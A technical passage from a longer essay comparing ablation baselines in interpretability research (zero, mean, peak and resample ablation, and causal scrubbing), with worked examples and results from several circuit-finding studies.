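On the IOI task, Li and Janson found that the median component's effect under optimal ablation was 11.1% of its effect under zero ablation. Zero ablation's ranking of components was also the least similar to the ranking from paired-prompt patching, with a rank correlation of 0.590. They got these results even though they did not ablate the first token position, which they excluded because every prompt has the same padding token there, so a component's value is constant and carries no information about the input.

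Zeroing also changes the scale of everything that remains. The rescaling step before the logits, called layer normalisation, divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually makes the stream shorter, so the network divides by a smaller number, S′, and the other components' contributions grow. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derive the change in the right token's logit when nothing else responds to the ablation:

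change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct contribution

Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head directly contributes 0.2 of that, and zeroing the head makes S/S′ equal to 1.02. The first term is then 0.3 and the second is about −0.2, so the logit rises by about 0.1 even though the head's direct contribution was positive.

Rushing and Nanda observed this in Pythia-160M, a small language model where only the final normalisation can respond to a change in the last layer's heads. Zeroing one of those heads sometimes raised the correct token's logit even when the head had been supporting it. On the 2% of tokens where another head's direct contribution was largest, the scale S fell in every case under zero ablation, in 98.75% of cases under mean ablation and in 90.66% under resampling. All three baselines therefore have this problem, but Rushing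 and Nanda consider zero the worst and advise researchers to avoid it or to hold the scale fixed.

The size of the distortion varies. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct contribution, averaged across many layers. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they audited to rescaling. However, their main intervention replaces a neuron's value with its value on the opposite statement, which doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream as zeroing a head does.

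These distortions can make a circuit look worse or better than it is. When Oskin removed the components that carried a prediction, the baseline mattered little, with the prediction changing in 81% of cases with zeros, 74% with means and 75% with resampled values. When Oskin instead kept only those components and replaced everything else, the prediction survived in 33% of cases with zeros but in only 5% with means and 3% with resampled values. Oskin's explanation is that most of what a model's components write lowers the logit of the token the model goes on to predict. In this model, these negative contributions were about twenty times as large as the net contribution in the token's favour. Setting everything outside the circuit to zero removes them, so the token's logit can end up higher than in the intact model.

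### Small circuits that zero makes possible

A search for the smallest circuit can exploit such effects. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with most weights fixed at zero, hoping that the few remaining connections would be easier to follow. Their pruning algorithm then learned which nodes (single neurons or channels) to keep for a given task and replaced the others with their means over the pretraining data.

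Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, replicated the work on two-layer models trained on simple stories. The tasks were choosing the pronoun that matches a name, solving a simplified form of IOI, and deciding whether a sentence ends in a full stop or a question mark. In every comparison but one, zero ablation gave smaller circuits than mean ablation at the same loss, usually much smaller. Drori therefore used zero ablation for the rest of the project, and then tested whether the circuits worked the way the full models did.

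One test used a nonsense task in which the circuit had to continue "when leo went to the woods," with "is", and the same sentence about Rita with "when". The pruning algorithm found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss, so the nonsense task needed more, but not many more given that the model had never learned it.

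Even on sensible tasks, some nodes played different roles in the circuit than in the full model. One node in an IOI circuit detected the gender of the first person named and lowered the logit for "him" when that person was female. In the full model, the same node's activation at the final token did not depend on the first name. In a pronoun circuit, a head that normally attends to the name attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because the nodes it kept respond almost exclusively to names.

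Drori's IOI circuits also generalised less well than the full model. The pruning data contained only prompts in which the two people had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that did not fit the second name. Many circuits did this and failed on prompts with two people of the same gender, where the full model was right 81% of the time.

Layer normalisation helped keep the circuits small. The residual stream had a smaller norm in the pruned models, so the final normalisation amplified the few nodes that remained. When Drori fixed the normalisation scales at their values in the full model, the circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. Fixing the scales did not reliably make the circuits more faithful. On same-gender prompts, it improved generalisation in a model whose vectors had 3,072 entries and worsened it in one with 1,024.

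Drori had adopted zero because it gave smaller circuits, and later wrote that the mean might have given more faithful ones, but with about 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching a pronoun to a name. Drori tested the faithfulness only of circuits pruned with zeros, not means, so the failures do not show that zero was to blame. A reader of the post blamed the search itself, arguing that an algorithm with enough nodes to choose from can find ablations, whether to zero or to the mean, that cancel out to give the desired answer. The reader concluded that an adversary should choose some of the ablations.

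Other researchers have found that zero ablation gives larger circuits. One commenter was surprised by Drori's result because "in our experiments we generally found the opposite". *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) also found that circuits needed more components under zero ablation to keep their performance. Zeroing could plausibly produce either result. It removes constants that the remaining components need, which makes a circuit larger, but it also removes opposing contributions and reduces the norm of the residual stream, which allows a smaller one. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the model, the task and the search method, so circuit size is poor evidence for or against a baseline.

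### Features that are usually off

Zero has a better claim when the component is a feature from a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that researchers train to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

activation ≈ b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + …

Each v is a direction, each f is the strength of a feature, and b is a constant vector. On any one input, nearly all the strengths are exactly zero, so setting f₁ to zero puts the feature in its most common state and leaves b unchanged. Adding 5 to every value of f₁ and subtracting 5v₁ from b would preserve the sum, but f₁ would then never be zero, which defeats the purpose of a sparse code. The recoding argument therefore has much less force here, although the zero point now depends on the autoencoder as well as the network.

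The components that feed a feature have no such off state. *Zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this* describes an independent researcher's search for the attention head behind a Gemma-2-2B feature that detects repeated words. Zeroing one head reduced the feature's activity by 57%, and the researcher had half-drafted a report of a one-head circuit before finding that mean ablation raised the activity by 7%. The test covered one layer of one model, and the author warns against relying on the exact effect sizes.

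Even for the features themselves, zero may not suit the question. Caples, Nainani and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, searched for circuits made of sparse features and replaced the discarded features with their means, because they wanted the circuits to contain only what varies between examples of a task. On a task about Python code, a feature that detects Python is active in every example. Mean ablation keeps this feature at its usual value, so the circuit can leave it out. Under zero ablation, the circuit would have to include it and every other feature that the task needs but that never varies.

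Suppose this feature has strength 10 on Python code, which makes up 1% of all text, and 0 elsewhere. Its mean is 0.1 over all text and 10 over the task's Python prompts, so zero is close to its normal value in general but far from normal for code. Zeroing it on a Python prompt tests what the model would do if it didn't detect the language, whereas Caples and colleagues wanted to know how the model distinguishes one piece of Python from another.

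## The component's mean or most common value

Replacing a component's output with its average keeps the constant part of the output and removes only what varies. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads that emerge when models learn to reason, splits a head's output into two terms:

A(x) = μ + δ(x)

Here μ is the head's average output over a reference distribution, and δ(x) is the output's departure from that average on input x. Zero ablation removes both terms, while mean ablation removes only δ(x). For Nanda's head that always adds 100 to the residual stream, δ(x) is always zero, so mean ablation has no effect. That is the right result if the question is what information the head's output carries about the input.

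Some researchers treat a component's typical value as its resting state, which would make it the natural baseline. A component has several typical values, including its mean and its most common value.

| Baseline | Replacement value |
|---|---|
| Mean over a reference distribution | E[A(X)], with X drawn from D and all token positions pooled |
| Mean at each token position | E[Aₜ(X)], computed separately for each position t |
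| Mean over altered prompts | E[Aₜ(π(X))], where π removes whatever solves the task |
| Peak (the mode) | the midpoint of the fullest bin in a histogram of A(X) |

Taking a separate mean for each position matters when a component's output changes steadily with position. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* reports nodes whose values grow steadily through the context, which makes the model attend more to recent tokens. A mean pooled over all positions would give the first few tokens a value that normally occurs much later. Taking the mean over altered prompts matters when every prompt in the task shares a clue, such as the repeated name in IOI.

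In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) proposed using a neuron's peak, its most common value, as the baseline. If a neuron outputs 0 on 90% of tokens and 10 on the rest, its peak is 0 and its mean is 1, a value it never outputs.

Because peak ablation treats each neuron separately, its result also depends on how one divides a vector into neurons. Suppose two neurons in an attention head output (1, 0) on 45% of tokens, (0, 1) on 35% and (0, 0) on 20%. Each neuron's most common value is 0, so peak ablation sets the pair to (0, 0), the rarest of the three combinations. We can rewrite the head so that one neuron holds the sum of the two values and the other holds the difference, and adjust the next matrix so that the model computes the same function. The most common sum and the most common difference are both 1, so peak ablation now sets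 the pair to values that correspond to the original (1, 0). The mean corresponds to (0.45, 0.35) in both versions.

### The resting-state argument

Pochinkov and colleagues offer a working model of how neurons behave. Spelled out, it gives the following argument for a typical value:

1. A neuron has a default value, which it outputs when the input contains nothing it responds to.
2. Most inputs contain nothing it responds to, so its mean or peak is close to the default.
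3. The default value carries no information that later layers use.
4. Every constant removes the same information, so constants differ only in the noise they add, which grows with their distance from the default.

If all this is true, setting a neuron to its typical value measures the cost of losing its information, with little else mixed in.

Many neurons seem to have a default activation. In the attention layers that Pochinkov and colleagues examined, most neurons had roughly symmetric distributions centred on zero. *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that most neurons, but not all, have a default activation of zero. Where a distribution is symmetric with a single peak at zero, the mean and the most common value are both zero, so the three baselines are the same. Only neurons with other distributions could show that one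 of these baselines is better than the others.

### Components with more than one usual value

In the language model RoBERTa, one neuron that Pochinkov and colleagues plotted has an activation distribution with two peaks, neither of them at zero. The component that outputs 4 for a singular subject and 6 for a plural one is an extreme case, with no default output because it always responds to something.

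The component's mean is 5, which it never outputs. Mean ablation therefore gives the next layer a value it has never received, which is why the readout (a − 5)² gave an output that no real input produces. *Beyond Importance* (2026) describes mean ablation as the standard way to remove a component "without distributional shock", but it causes one in this case.

Unlike the mean in this example, the peak is a value that occurs. But if 51% of subjects are singular, the peak is 4, and peak ablation gives every subject the singular value. The peak is also unstable. If the share of singular subjects falls from 51% to 49%, the peak jumps from 4 to 6, while the mean moves only from 4.98 to 5.02.

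A mean can also coincide with a meaningful value. One node in the weight-sparse transformers has three levels, for code outside any list, inside a list, and inside a nested list. If the levels are evenly spaced and equally common, the mean equals the middle level, so mean ablation marks every token as inside a list.

### Different datasets, different means

A mean over web text and a mean over task prompts remove different things. Writing them as μ(web) and μ(task), a component's output is the sum of three terms:

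A(x) = [A(x) − μ(task)] + [μ(task) − μ(web)] + μ(web)

A component's output on a task prompt is the sum of three terms. The first is the output minus the task mean, which varies between the task's prompts. The second is the task mean minus the mean over web text, which distinguishes the task's prompts from other text. The third is the web mean, which is constant background. Replacing the output with the task mean removes only the first term, replacing it with the web mean removes the first two, and replacing it with zero removes all three. For example, if a feature has strength 10 on Python code and 0 elsewhere, Python makes up 1% of all text, and the task's prompts are all Python, then the terms on each prompt are 0, 9.9 and 0.1.

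The mean over all the training data depends on the mixture of text the developers collected, although a defender of the resting state could say it is the real mean because the network adapted to that data. If the developers had doubled the share of Python, the feature's mean would have doubled to 0.2, even if the feature worked the same way.

Small changes to a reference distribution can also alter results. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) studied how models learn arbitrary labels from examples in the prompt, such as "foo" for pleasant sentences and "bar" for unpleasant ones. They ablated the heads outside a proposed circuit and measured the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label. Their dataset repeated the same sentences with different labels. At first they averaged over all versions, and for resampling they took values from the next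 prompt in the file. For some prompts, the next one had the same sentences with the labels swapped, so it supplied the opposite answer. For others, the next one had different labels in the same arrangement, which could only help the correct answer.

Gao and Gao then restricted both references to prompts with the same set of labels, and one of their results reversed. On one kind of label, a 79-head circuit in the model Qwen3-4B had scored 0.49 above the intact model's 0.55, but after the restriction it scored 0.28 below it. This reversal occurred under resampling, but the original averages had also mixed label sets.

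### Components that rarely move

Some components hardly vary but are essential. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a handful of numbers in the residual stream that are thousands of times larger than the median and nearly the same on every input. The largest in LLaMA2-7B averaged about 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141. The table shows the results of overwriting these numbers at one layer. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

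| LLaMA2-7B | Perplexity on WikiText | Average accuracy on five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| Massive activations set to zero | infinite | 36.75% |
| Massive activations set to their means | 5.47 | 68.94% |

*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on more models. Zeroing the massive activations raised perplexity on WikiText from 7.26 to 18,441 in LLaMA-3.2-3B, but only from 6.08 to 6.23 in Phi-4. Setting them to their means changed almost nothing in any model. Owen and colleagues computed one mean for the first token and another for later tokens, because the activations differ greatly in size between the two.

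Mean ablation would rank the massive activations of LLaMA2-7B among the least important numbers in the network. That ranking is correct if importance means how much information an activation carries about the input, but it would badly mislead an engineer who wanted to know which activations the network needs.

A component that is usually inactive can also be informative through its inactivity, just as a silent smoke alarm is evidence that there is no fire. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) provides a likely example. The study identified 188 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B whose activations on English differ from those on six other languages, averaging 0.05 on English text and 0.69 on the others. Setting these neurons to zero raised the model's loss on English by only 0.011, whereas setting them to their means over the other languages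 raised it by 1.466.

According to the paper, zeroing these neurons barely changes anything because their normal value on English is close to zero. If that is right, replacing them with their mean over English text should do little either. A broader average would not help much, because on a corpus that is 90% English their overall mean would be about 0.11. Yet later layers apparently use the low value as a sign that the text is English. Setting the neurons to their usual value preserves that sign, which is correct on English text.

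Setting the neurons to zero or to their mean on the other languages (0.69) removes everything they reveal about the input, because both values are constants. But the mean did over 100 times as much damage. Since 0.69 is not a strange value for these neurons, the extra damage looks more like the effect of false information about the language than of noise. This is a problem for the idea that a default value carries no information, and for the idea that constants differ only in how much noise they add.

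However, this explanation may be incomplete. The Spanish neurons in the same model average −0.01 on the other languages, which is almost zero, yet the loss on Spanish rose by 0.165 when their values were replaced with zeros and by 1.843 when they were replaced with means. Perhaps a few neurons with means far from zero caused most of the larger increase, but the averages can't show this.

### An early comparison

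Pochinkov and colleagues tested their working model on Mistral 7B, OPT 1.3B, RoBERTa Large and the image classifier ViT Base. They ablated randomly chosen attention neurons in steps of 10% until none were left, and repeated this with three random seeds. They scored the language models on 100,000 tokens and the classifier on 1,000 images. The table gives the percentage of correct top predictions for three of the models with half their attention neurons ablated.

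| Replacement | Mistral 7B | RoBERTa Large | ViT Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.1 | 73.0 | 80.3 |
| Peak | 51.3 | 52.6 | 47.7 |
| Mean | 49.7 | 51.1 | 48.7 |
| Zero | 48.0 | 48.7 | 48.7 |
| Resampling | 17.9 to 27.0 | 16.1 to 24.8 | 39.3 |

In OPT, the loss rose from 2.24 to 2.93 with peaks, 3.09 with means and 3.19 with zeros, and to between 4.26 and 4.89 with resampling. The peak was usually the least harmful baseline, but only by a small margin, and in ViT the differences between the three constants were within the variation across seeds. With 90% of RoBERTa's neurons ablated, zeros did best, with an accuracy of 11.2%, compared with 10.5% for means and 6.4% for peaks.

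The poor results for resampling need careful interpretation. Pochinkov and colleagues took the replacement values from runs on random characters, random tokens or text that OPT had generated, and for the image classifier from random pixels. Circuit researchers instead take them from other task inputs. Strange inputs can't fully explain the poor results, though, because generated text did more damage to Mistral than random characters or tokens did.

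The resting-state argument predicts this ranking, but the ranking is weak evidence for a resting state. A constant near the centre of a neuron's distribution is close to most of its actual values, so it will usually do little damage whether or not the centre represents the absence of a signal. The comparison also assumes that a good baseline does little damage, and someone who wants to know how much a network depends on a component may not accept that.

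### Means in circuit research

Researchers who test circuits often choose the mean for practical reasons, without claiming it is a resting state. The OpenAI team used means over their Python pretraining data, even though they had chosen a normalisation method that gives zero a privileged meaning in the residual stream.

They accept that causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, is a stricter test. It requires that any node a researcher calls irrelevant can take any value it had during pretraining without harming performance, and that values with the same supposed meaning be interchangeable. Mean ablation is strictly weaker because it tries only one value for each irrelevant node. The team found the full irrelevance test much harder to pass, and their circuits passed the interchange test on only some tasks.

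They defend the mean against three objections from Chan and colleagues: that it can put the network in unfamiliar states, affect the score unpredictably, and remove variation the network needs. They argue that unfamiliar states should hurt performance much more often than they help, so mean ablation is more likely to make circuits look too large than too small. To guard against the third problem, they also ablated the circuit and left everything else intact, and performance collapsed.

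This defence works better for an arbitrary ablation than for one an algorithm has selected. As a reader of Drori's replication objected, a search for small circuits can find the cases in which ablation errors help, even if those cases are rare. Ablating the circuit shows that the model needs its nodes, but not that they normally work the way they do in the isolated circuit.

The team favors the mean because it gives more complete circuits than paired prompts do. In one of their tasks, the model must continue a variable's name with ".add" if the variable is a set or "+=" if it is a string. The two prompts in each pair use the same variable name and differ only in how the code first defines the variable. Patching between them never changes the name, so it misses the part of the circuit that copies the name to the end of the prompt. A mean over pretraining data removes the name, so the circuit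 must include that part. In early experiments, paired prompts made good scores much easier to reach, but the team found the resulting circuits unsatisfying.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, show how a more recent circuit study uses the mean. They looked for the MLP neurons with which Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects, and found that about 200 were enough for almost perfect scores. Everything outside the circuit took its mean over a dataset. Their score also compares the circuit with a network in which every node is ablated:

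faithfulness = (circuit − all ablated) / (full model − all ablated)

Each term is an average logit difference between the right and wrong verb forms. The baseline affects the result in two ways, through the circuit's score and through the fully ablated network's score. Suppose the full model scores 4 and the circuit scores 3.4. Faithfulness is 80% if the fully ablated network scores 1, but 88% if it scores −1.

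Arora and colleagues chose which neurons to include in the circuit by estimating each neuron's effect relative to its value on a paired prompt, or relative to zero when they had no pairs. They then tested the chosen circuit with means. When they repeated the tests that had no pairs using zero ablation, the same neurons and selection method came out best, so their comparison of methods does not seem to depend on the mean.

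Other studies use the mean to check results obtained with a different baseline. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), ablating five heads of Llama-3.1-8B reduced performance on mathematical word problems by about 41% with zeros and 36% with means. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated neurons associated with particular kinds of task in a 32-billion-parameter model. For one kind, accuracy on those tasks fell by 8.5 percentage points with zeros and 6.2 with means, while accuracy on other tasks fell by 0.7 and 0.6 points. This agreement suggests that the ablated components mattered mainly because of the variation in their output, which both baselines remove.

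*Thinking Sparks!* used zeros because the means it tried often failed to distinguish important groups of heads from others. Zeros are reasonable for testing what happens when a head is removed completely, which is how the paper presents its test. But mean ablation may produce small differences because the heads vary little across the reference prompts, or because other heads compensate for the frozen ones, so small differences are not necessarily a fault in the method.

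## Resampling from the training or task distribution

Unlike zero and mean ablation, resample ablation inserts only values that the component produces. Over many draws, these values have the same average and spread as the component's ordinary output, and differ only in being unconnected to the current input. Invertibly recoding a single component's activations also doesn't change the effect of resampling them, though it can change the effects of zero and mean ablation. These are strong reasons to treat resampling as the right baseline in general.

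In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues argue for resampling because it fits what researchers usually mean when they say a component doesn't matter. They mean that its output carries no information relevant to the behaviour they are studying, even if later layers need that output to stay within its usual range. Resampling tests this claim directly, because it keeps the output in that range but breaks its link with the current input. Inserting huge numbers would instead test whether the network uses the output at all, and would break almost any network.

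### Causal scrubbing

Chan and colleagues built a general test, causal scrubbing, on this argument. The researcher explains how a network works by supplying a graph of its computation, a simpler graph that interprets it, and a map between the two. Any component the map leaves out counts as irrelevant. The test then swaps activations in every way that should be harmless if the explanation is right, and measures whether the network's performance holds.

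In one of their examples, the input contains three numbers. The hypothesis is that component A computes whether the first number exceeds 3, B computes whether the second does, D computes whether at least one of them does, and C is irrelevant. The test then runs as follows:

1. Draw a reference input, such as (5, 6, 7), and note the right answer.
2. Work backwards from the output. For each component with a hypothesised meaning, draw another input on which that meaning has the same value. For A, (8, 0, 4) will do, because 8 also exceeds 3.
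3. For irrelevant components such as C, draw any input.
4. Do the same for whatever feeds each component. A should depend only on the first number, so its other two numbers can come from anywhere.
5. Run the network on this patchwork and score the output against the right answer for the reference input.
6. Average over many reference inputs and compare the result with the intact network's average.

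Chan and colleagues usually report the percentage of loss recovered, on a scale where the intact network scores 100% and a network whose outputs have been shuffled among the inputs scores 0%. Ordinary resample ablation is the special case of their method in which the hypothesis is only that one component is irrelevant.

Chan and colleagues tried the method on a three-layer transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. They hypothesized that two attention heads check whether the string has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, while a third checks whether every opening parenthesis is later closed. This hypothesis recovered 88% of the loss. The score rose to 93% when they added that the first two heads also check whether the string starts with an opening parenthesis. Only strings such as ")(()" distinguish the two versions, and they warn that the test barely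 lowers the score when a hypothesis names a wrong feature that is highly correlated with the right one.

The test can also reject a popular explanation. Induction heads look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. Chan and colleagues tested three claims about where these heads get their information in a two-layer language model. The claims recovered 51%, 79% and 90% of the loss separately but only 35% together, where 0% is the loss when the heads' whole output is resampled. A more complicated account recovered 89%.

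### Three objections to zero and the mean

Chan and colleagues object that zero and mean ablation push a network into unfamiliar states for no principled reason. If a component's activations form a cloud in two dimensions, neither zero nor the mean has to lie inside it. They concede that zero is slightly more reasonable if the network was trained with dropout. The objection is correct for the component that outputs 4 or 6, whose mean of 5 never occurs, but it is weak for the many neurons whose values cluster around zero. Resampling guarantees only that the component's own value is familiar. A head's output favouring "Nora" is ordinary in itself but may not fit a sentence about John and Mary.

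They also object that zero and mean ablation can have unpredictable effects on measured performance. Suppose a component is irrelevant on some data, but setting it to its mean, a value that never occurred in training, happens to increase the network's outputs. Mean ablation will then look harmful where its outputs are usually too high and helpful where they are usually too low. For example, if the ablation adds 1 to every output, an error of 1 becomes 2 and an error of −1 becomes 0, so the squared error rises from 1 to 4 in the first case and falls from 1 to 0 in the second. Resampling changes nothing, because every value the component takes on this data leads to the same output.

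This objection is right that the mean can make an irrelevant component look relevant. But the effect changes sign only because the score is based on the correct answers. If it were based on the network's own answers, the ablation would have an effect of 1 in both cases, which is still wrong but predictable. Resampling prevents the problem only if the draws come from data on which the component is irrelevant.

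The remaining objection is that zero and mean ablation remove variation that the network relies on. Chan and colleagues imagine a network with three modules, trained with dropout. The network normally uses M1 and M2, but when dropout removes M2, it uses M3 instead and does almost as well. If M2's mean is zero, zero and mean ablation both make the network switch to M3, so M2 appears to do nothing. Resampling M2 does not trigger the switch, and performance drops.

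To make the example concrete, suppose M2 and M3 each signal the right answer with 1 or −1, and the next layer reads M3 only if M2 outputs 0. Setting M2 to 0 leaves every answer right, while resampling it makes half the answers wrong. Resampling shows that the network normally uses M2, and zero ablation shows that it can answer correctly without it. The example therefore shows that a network can use M2 even if ablating M2 to zero does no harm, but it does not show that zero is the wrong baseline for testing whether the network needs M2.

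Chan and colleagues call this example somewhat unrealistic, though the heads that take over in GPT-2 small when others are ablated resemble M3. Resampling M2 would not reveal M3, and neither would resampling M3, because the next layer ignores M3 while M2 is working. *Conditional Co-Ablation* ranked heads by the effect of ablating each one alone and scored how well the ranking identified backup heads on the IOI task, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect. The ranking scored 0.691 with resampling, 0.753 with means and 0.603 with zeros. The paper's own method, which ablates heads in combination, scored at least 0.941 with every baseline, so combining ablations mattered more for finding backups than the choice of baseline.

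### Twice the effect of the mean

Resampling removes the component's information about the current input, but it also inserts information about another one. When the readout is linear and the measure is squared error, this exactly doubles the effect. Suppose the next layer computes bA + c, where A has mean μ and variance σ², and let A′ be the component's value on an independently drawn input. The effects are:

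mean ablation: E[(bμ − bA)²] = b²σ²

resample ablation: E[(bA′ − bA)²] = b²E[((A′ − μ) − (A − μ))²] = b²(σ² + σ²) = 2b²σ²

The cross term in the second line is zero because A and A′ are independent. One σ² comes from losing the right value and the other from the random value that replaces it. This is why, when the next layer computed a − 5, the component that outputs 4 or 6 had an effect of 1 under mean ablation and 2 under resampling.

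Statisticians know the same result from permutation importance, which measures how much shuffling one input variable's values across the dataset increases a model's error. *Correlation and variable importance in random forests* (2013) shows that in additive models this importance equals the variance of the variable's contribution "up to a factor 2", and stresses that the result depends on additivity. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) derives the factor for linear regression.

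If the readout is a function g of the component alone, resampling has an effect of 2Var[g(A)], while mean ablation has an effect of Var[g(A)] + (E[g(A)] − g(μ))². Resampling therefore never has more than twice the effect of mean ablation, and it can have a smaller effect than mean ablation. This limit no longer holds when the readout also depends on another component. The table adds a readout that compares the component's value, a, with a copy of it, w, held elsewhere in the network.

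| Next layer computes | Effect of mean ablation | Effect of resampling |
|---|---|---|
| a − 5 | 1 | 2 |
| (a − 5)² | 1 | 0 |
| (a − w)² | 1 | 8 |

In the last row, the readout is normally 0 because a and w agree. Setting a to 5 changes the readout to 1. A resampled value of a agrees with w half the time and otherwise changes the readout to 4. That is a squared change of 16, so the average squared change is 8. Most of this effect comes from the contradiction between a and w.

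A constant factor of two would not change the ranking of components, since it would double every effect. The other two rows show why rankings can change anyway. For the median component on the IOI task, Li and Janson found that the effect under optimal ablation was 33.0% of the effect under mean ablation and 17.7% of the effect under resampling. Dividing the first percentage by the second suggests that the effect under resampling was about 1.9 times the effect under mean ablation. This ratio is rough because each percentage is a separate median. A value near two is not surprising, though, because their measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, behaves much like squared error when the changes are small.

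### Which inputs to draw from

A resampled activation carries whatever the inputs in the reference distribution have in common, so ablation leaves that information in place. For a head that copies the answer on the IOI task, the choice of distribution has these consequences:

| Source of the draws | What the replacement can still convey |
|---|---|
| General web text | Nothing specific to the task |
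| ABC prompts, with three different names | A name should come next |
| Ordinary IOI prompts | A name should come next, and one name occurs twice |
| IOI prompts whose answer is "Mary" | All of this, and that the answer is "Mary" |

The choice of distribution also determines whether the feature that detects Python code seems to matter. Resampling its activation from Python prompts always replaces 10 with 10 and has no effect, whereas resampling from all the training data replaces 10 with 0 in 99% of draws.

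One reason to resample from the training data is that it shaped the network. But a draw from all of it tests whether a component matters for recognising the task as well as for solving it, and researchers often want to study only the solution. Chan and colleagues draw from whichever dataset defines the behaviour they want to explain. For the parenthesis checker, they used only randomly generated strings, although the training data also contained adversarial ones, and they say they did so mostly for convenience. For induction heads, they scored the model only on text ending in tokens for which induction tends to help. These choices are sensible for testing those explanations, but they make resampling the right baseline only relative to the chosen dataset.

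Token positions raise the same problem. *Conditional Co-Ablation* pooled all positions for resampling, as it did for means, so a head's output at the end of one sentence might be replaced with its output at a comma in the middle of another. This removes positional information that resampling from the same position would have kept.

A researcher could try to avoid contradictions by drawing only from inputs that resemble the current one. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) calculates the difference this makes in a linear model whose variables each have variance 1. If a variable has coefficient β and correlation ρ with another variable, shuffling it freely has an effect of 2β², whereas drawing it conditionally on the other variable has an effect of 2β²(1 − ρ²). At a correlation of 0.9, the conditional effect is 0.38β².

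Conditioning a resampled value on the earlier layers can remove the intervention's effect entirely. Those layers determine the component's value, so a draw that must match everything they computed can only return the original value. An independent draw does not have to match any of it. Any option in between requires choosing which facts to hold fixed, and the network does not determine that choice.

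Causal scrubbing takes that decision from the hypothesis, since a component with a hypothesised meaning receives values only from inputs that share it. This makes the test precise, but a false hypothesis can then give the network information it never had. Chan and colleagues illustrate this with a guessing game about the last bit of a scrambled number:

| Mode | Right guess | Wrong guess | "I don't know" |
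|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Hard | 10 | −20 | 0 |

A network that cannot unscramble the number does best by guessing in easy mode, which earns 0.5 on average, and saying "I don't know" in hard mode, which earns nothing. If both modes are equally common, it averages 0.25. Suppose someone hypothesises that the network guesses in easy mode but outputs the right answer in hard mode. For a hard input whose answer is 1, causal scrubbing may draw any hard input whose answer is 1 or any easy input on which the network guesses 1. Half the draws are easy inputs, and each of these replaces "I don't know" with a right answer worth 10.

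The scrubbed network therefore averages 5 in hard mode. In easy mode, its average falls to 0.25 because half of its guesses become "I don't know". Overall it averages 2.625, more than ten times the intact network's score, although the hypothesis is false. An independent draw could not give the network the answer in this way.

### Drawing values together or separately

When several components are irrelevant, researchers also have to decide whether to take their replacement values from the same input. Chan and colleagues give the example of a network with four irrelevant activations, two feeding one important component and two feeding another. The replacement values could come from one input, from a separate input for each pair, or from a separate input for each activation. They consider all three options reasonable and say that each tests a slightly different hypothesis. Separate draws test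 the stronger claim that irrelevant components need not even be consistent with one another.

By default, Chan and colleagues draw one input for all the irrelevant activations that feed the same important component. They reject separate draws for every node partly because the result would depend on how one divides the network into nodes. They also want the network's inputs to keep some of their usual correlations, though they are unsure which ones matter.

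The parenthesis checker shows how much this can affect a score. The head that checks whether opening parentheses are later closed reads a sum of five terms at each position. When Chan and colleagues drew the whole sum from one input, the hypothesis recovered 77% of the loss. Splitting the sum between two inputs raised this to 81%, and splitting it among four raised it to 84%, even though these more specific hypotheses should have been harder to satisfy.

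Chan and colleagues' explanation is that some strings carry a faint signal of imbalance at a position where the hypothesis predicts none. The head responds to such a signal at any position, so drawing one such string can change the answer. Mixing terms from several strings dilutes the signal. Chan and colleagues reject the higher scores because a hypothesis that allows separate draws also allows joint ones, and with joint draws the score is still 77%. They suggest letting an adversary require that terms be drawn together.

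A simple calculation shows how far dilution can go. Split a component with variance σ² into k identical parts, each carrying 1/k of its output, and let the next layer add them up. If each part's replacement comes from a different input, the variance of their sum is σ²/k, so the effect is:

σ² + σ²/k

With one part, this is 2σ², the usual effect of resampling. With ten parts it is 1.1σ², and as k grows it approaches σ², the effect of mean ablation. The network computes the same function in every case. The effect of resampling therefore doesn't change when a single component, or a group resampled together, is recoded, but it does change with the number of parts that are resampled separately.

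Separate draws can also make components look more important than they are. Suppose one component outputs s and another outputs −s, where s is equally likely to be 1 or −1, and the next layer adds them. The sum is always 0, and it stays 0 if both replacement values come from the same input. Drawing them separately breaks this cancellation, so the sum becomes 2 or −2 half the time and the average squared change is 2.

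### A possible artefact of resampling

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that resampling can make circuits look more specialised than they are. The team tested whether language models use different circuits for common and rare words. Each prompt contained five words, then a target word, ten distractors, and the same five words again, and the model had to produce the target. All the words in a prompt came from one frequency band, so they were about equally common in the training data. The team extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, using four bands and a mixed control.

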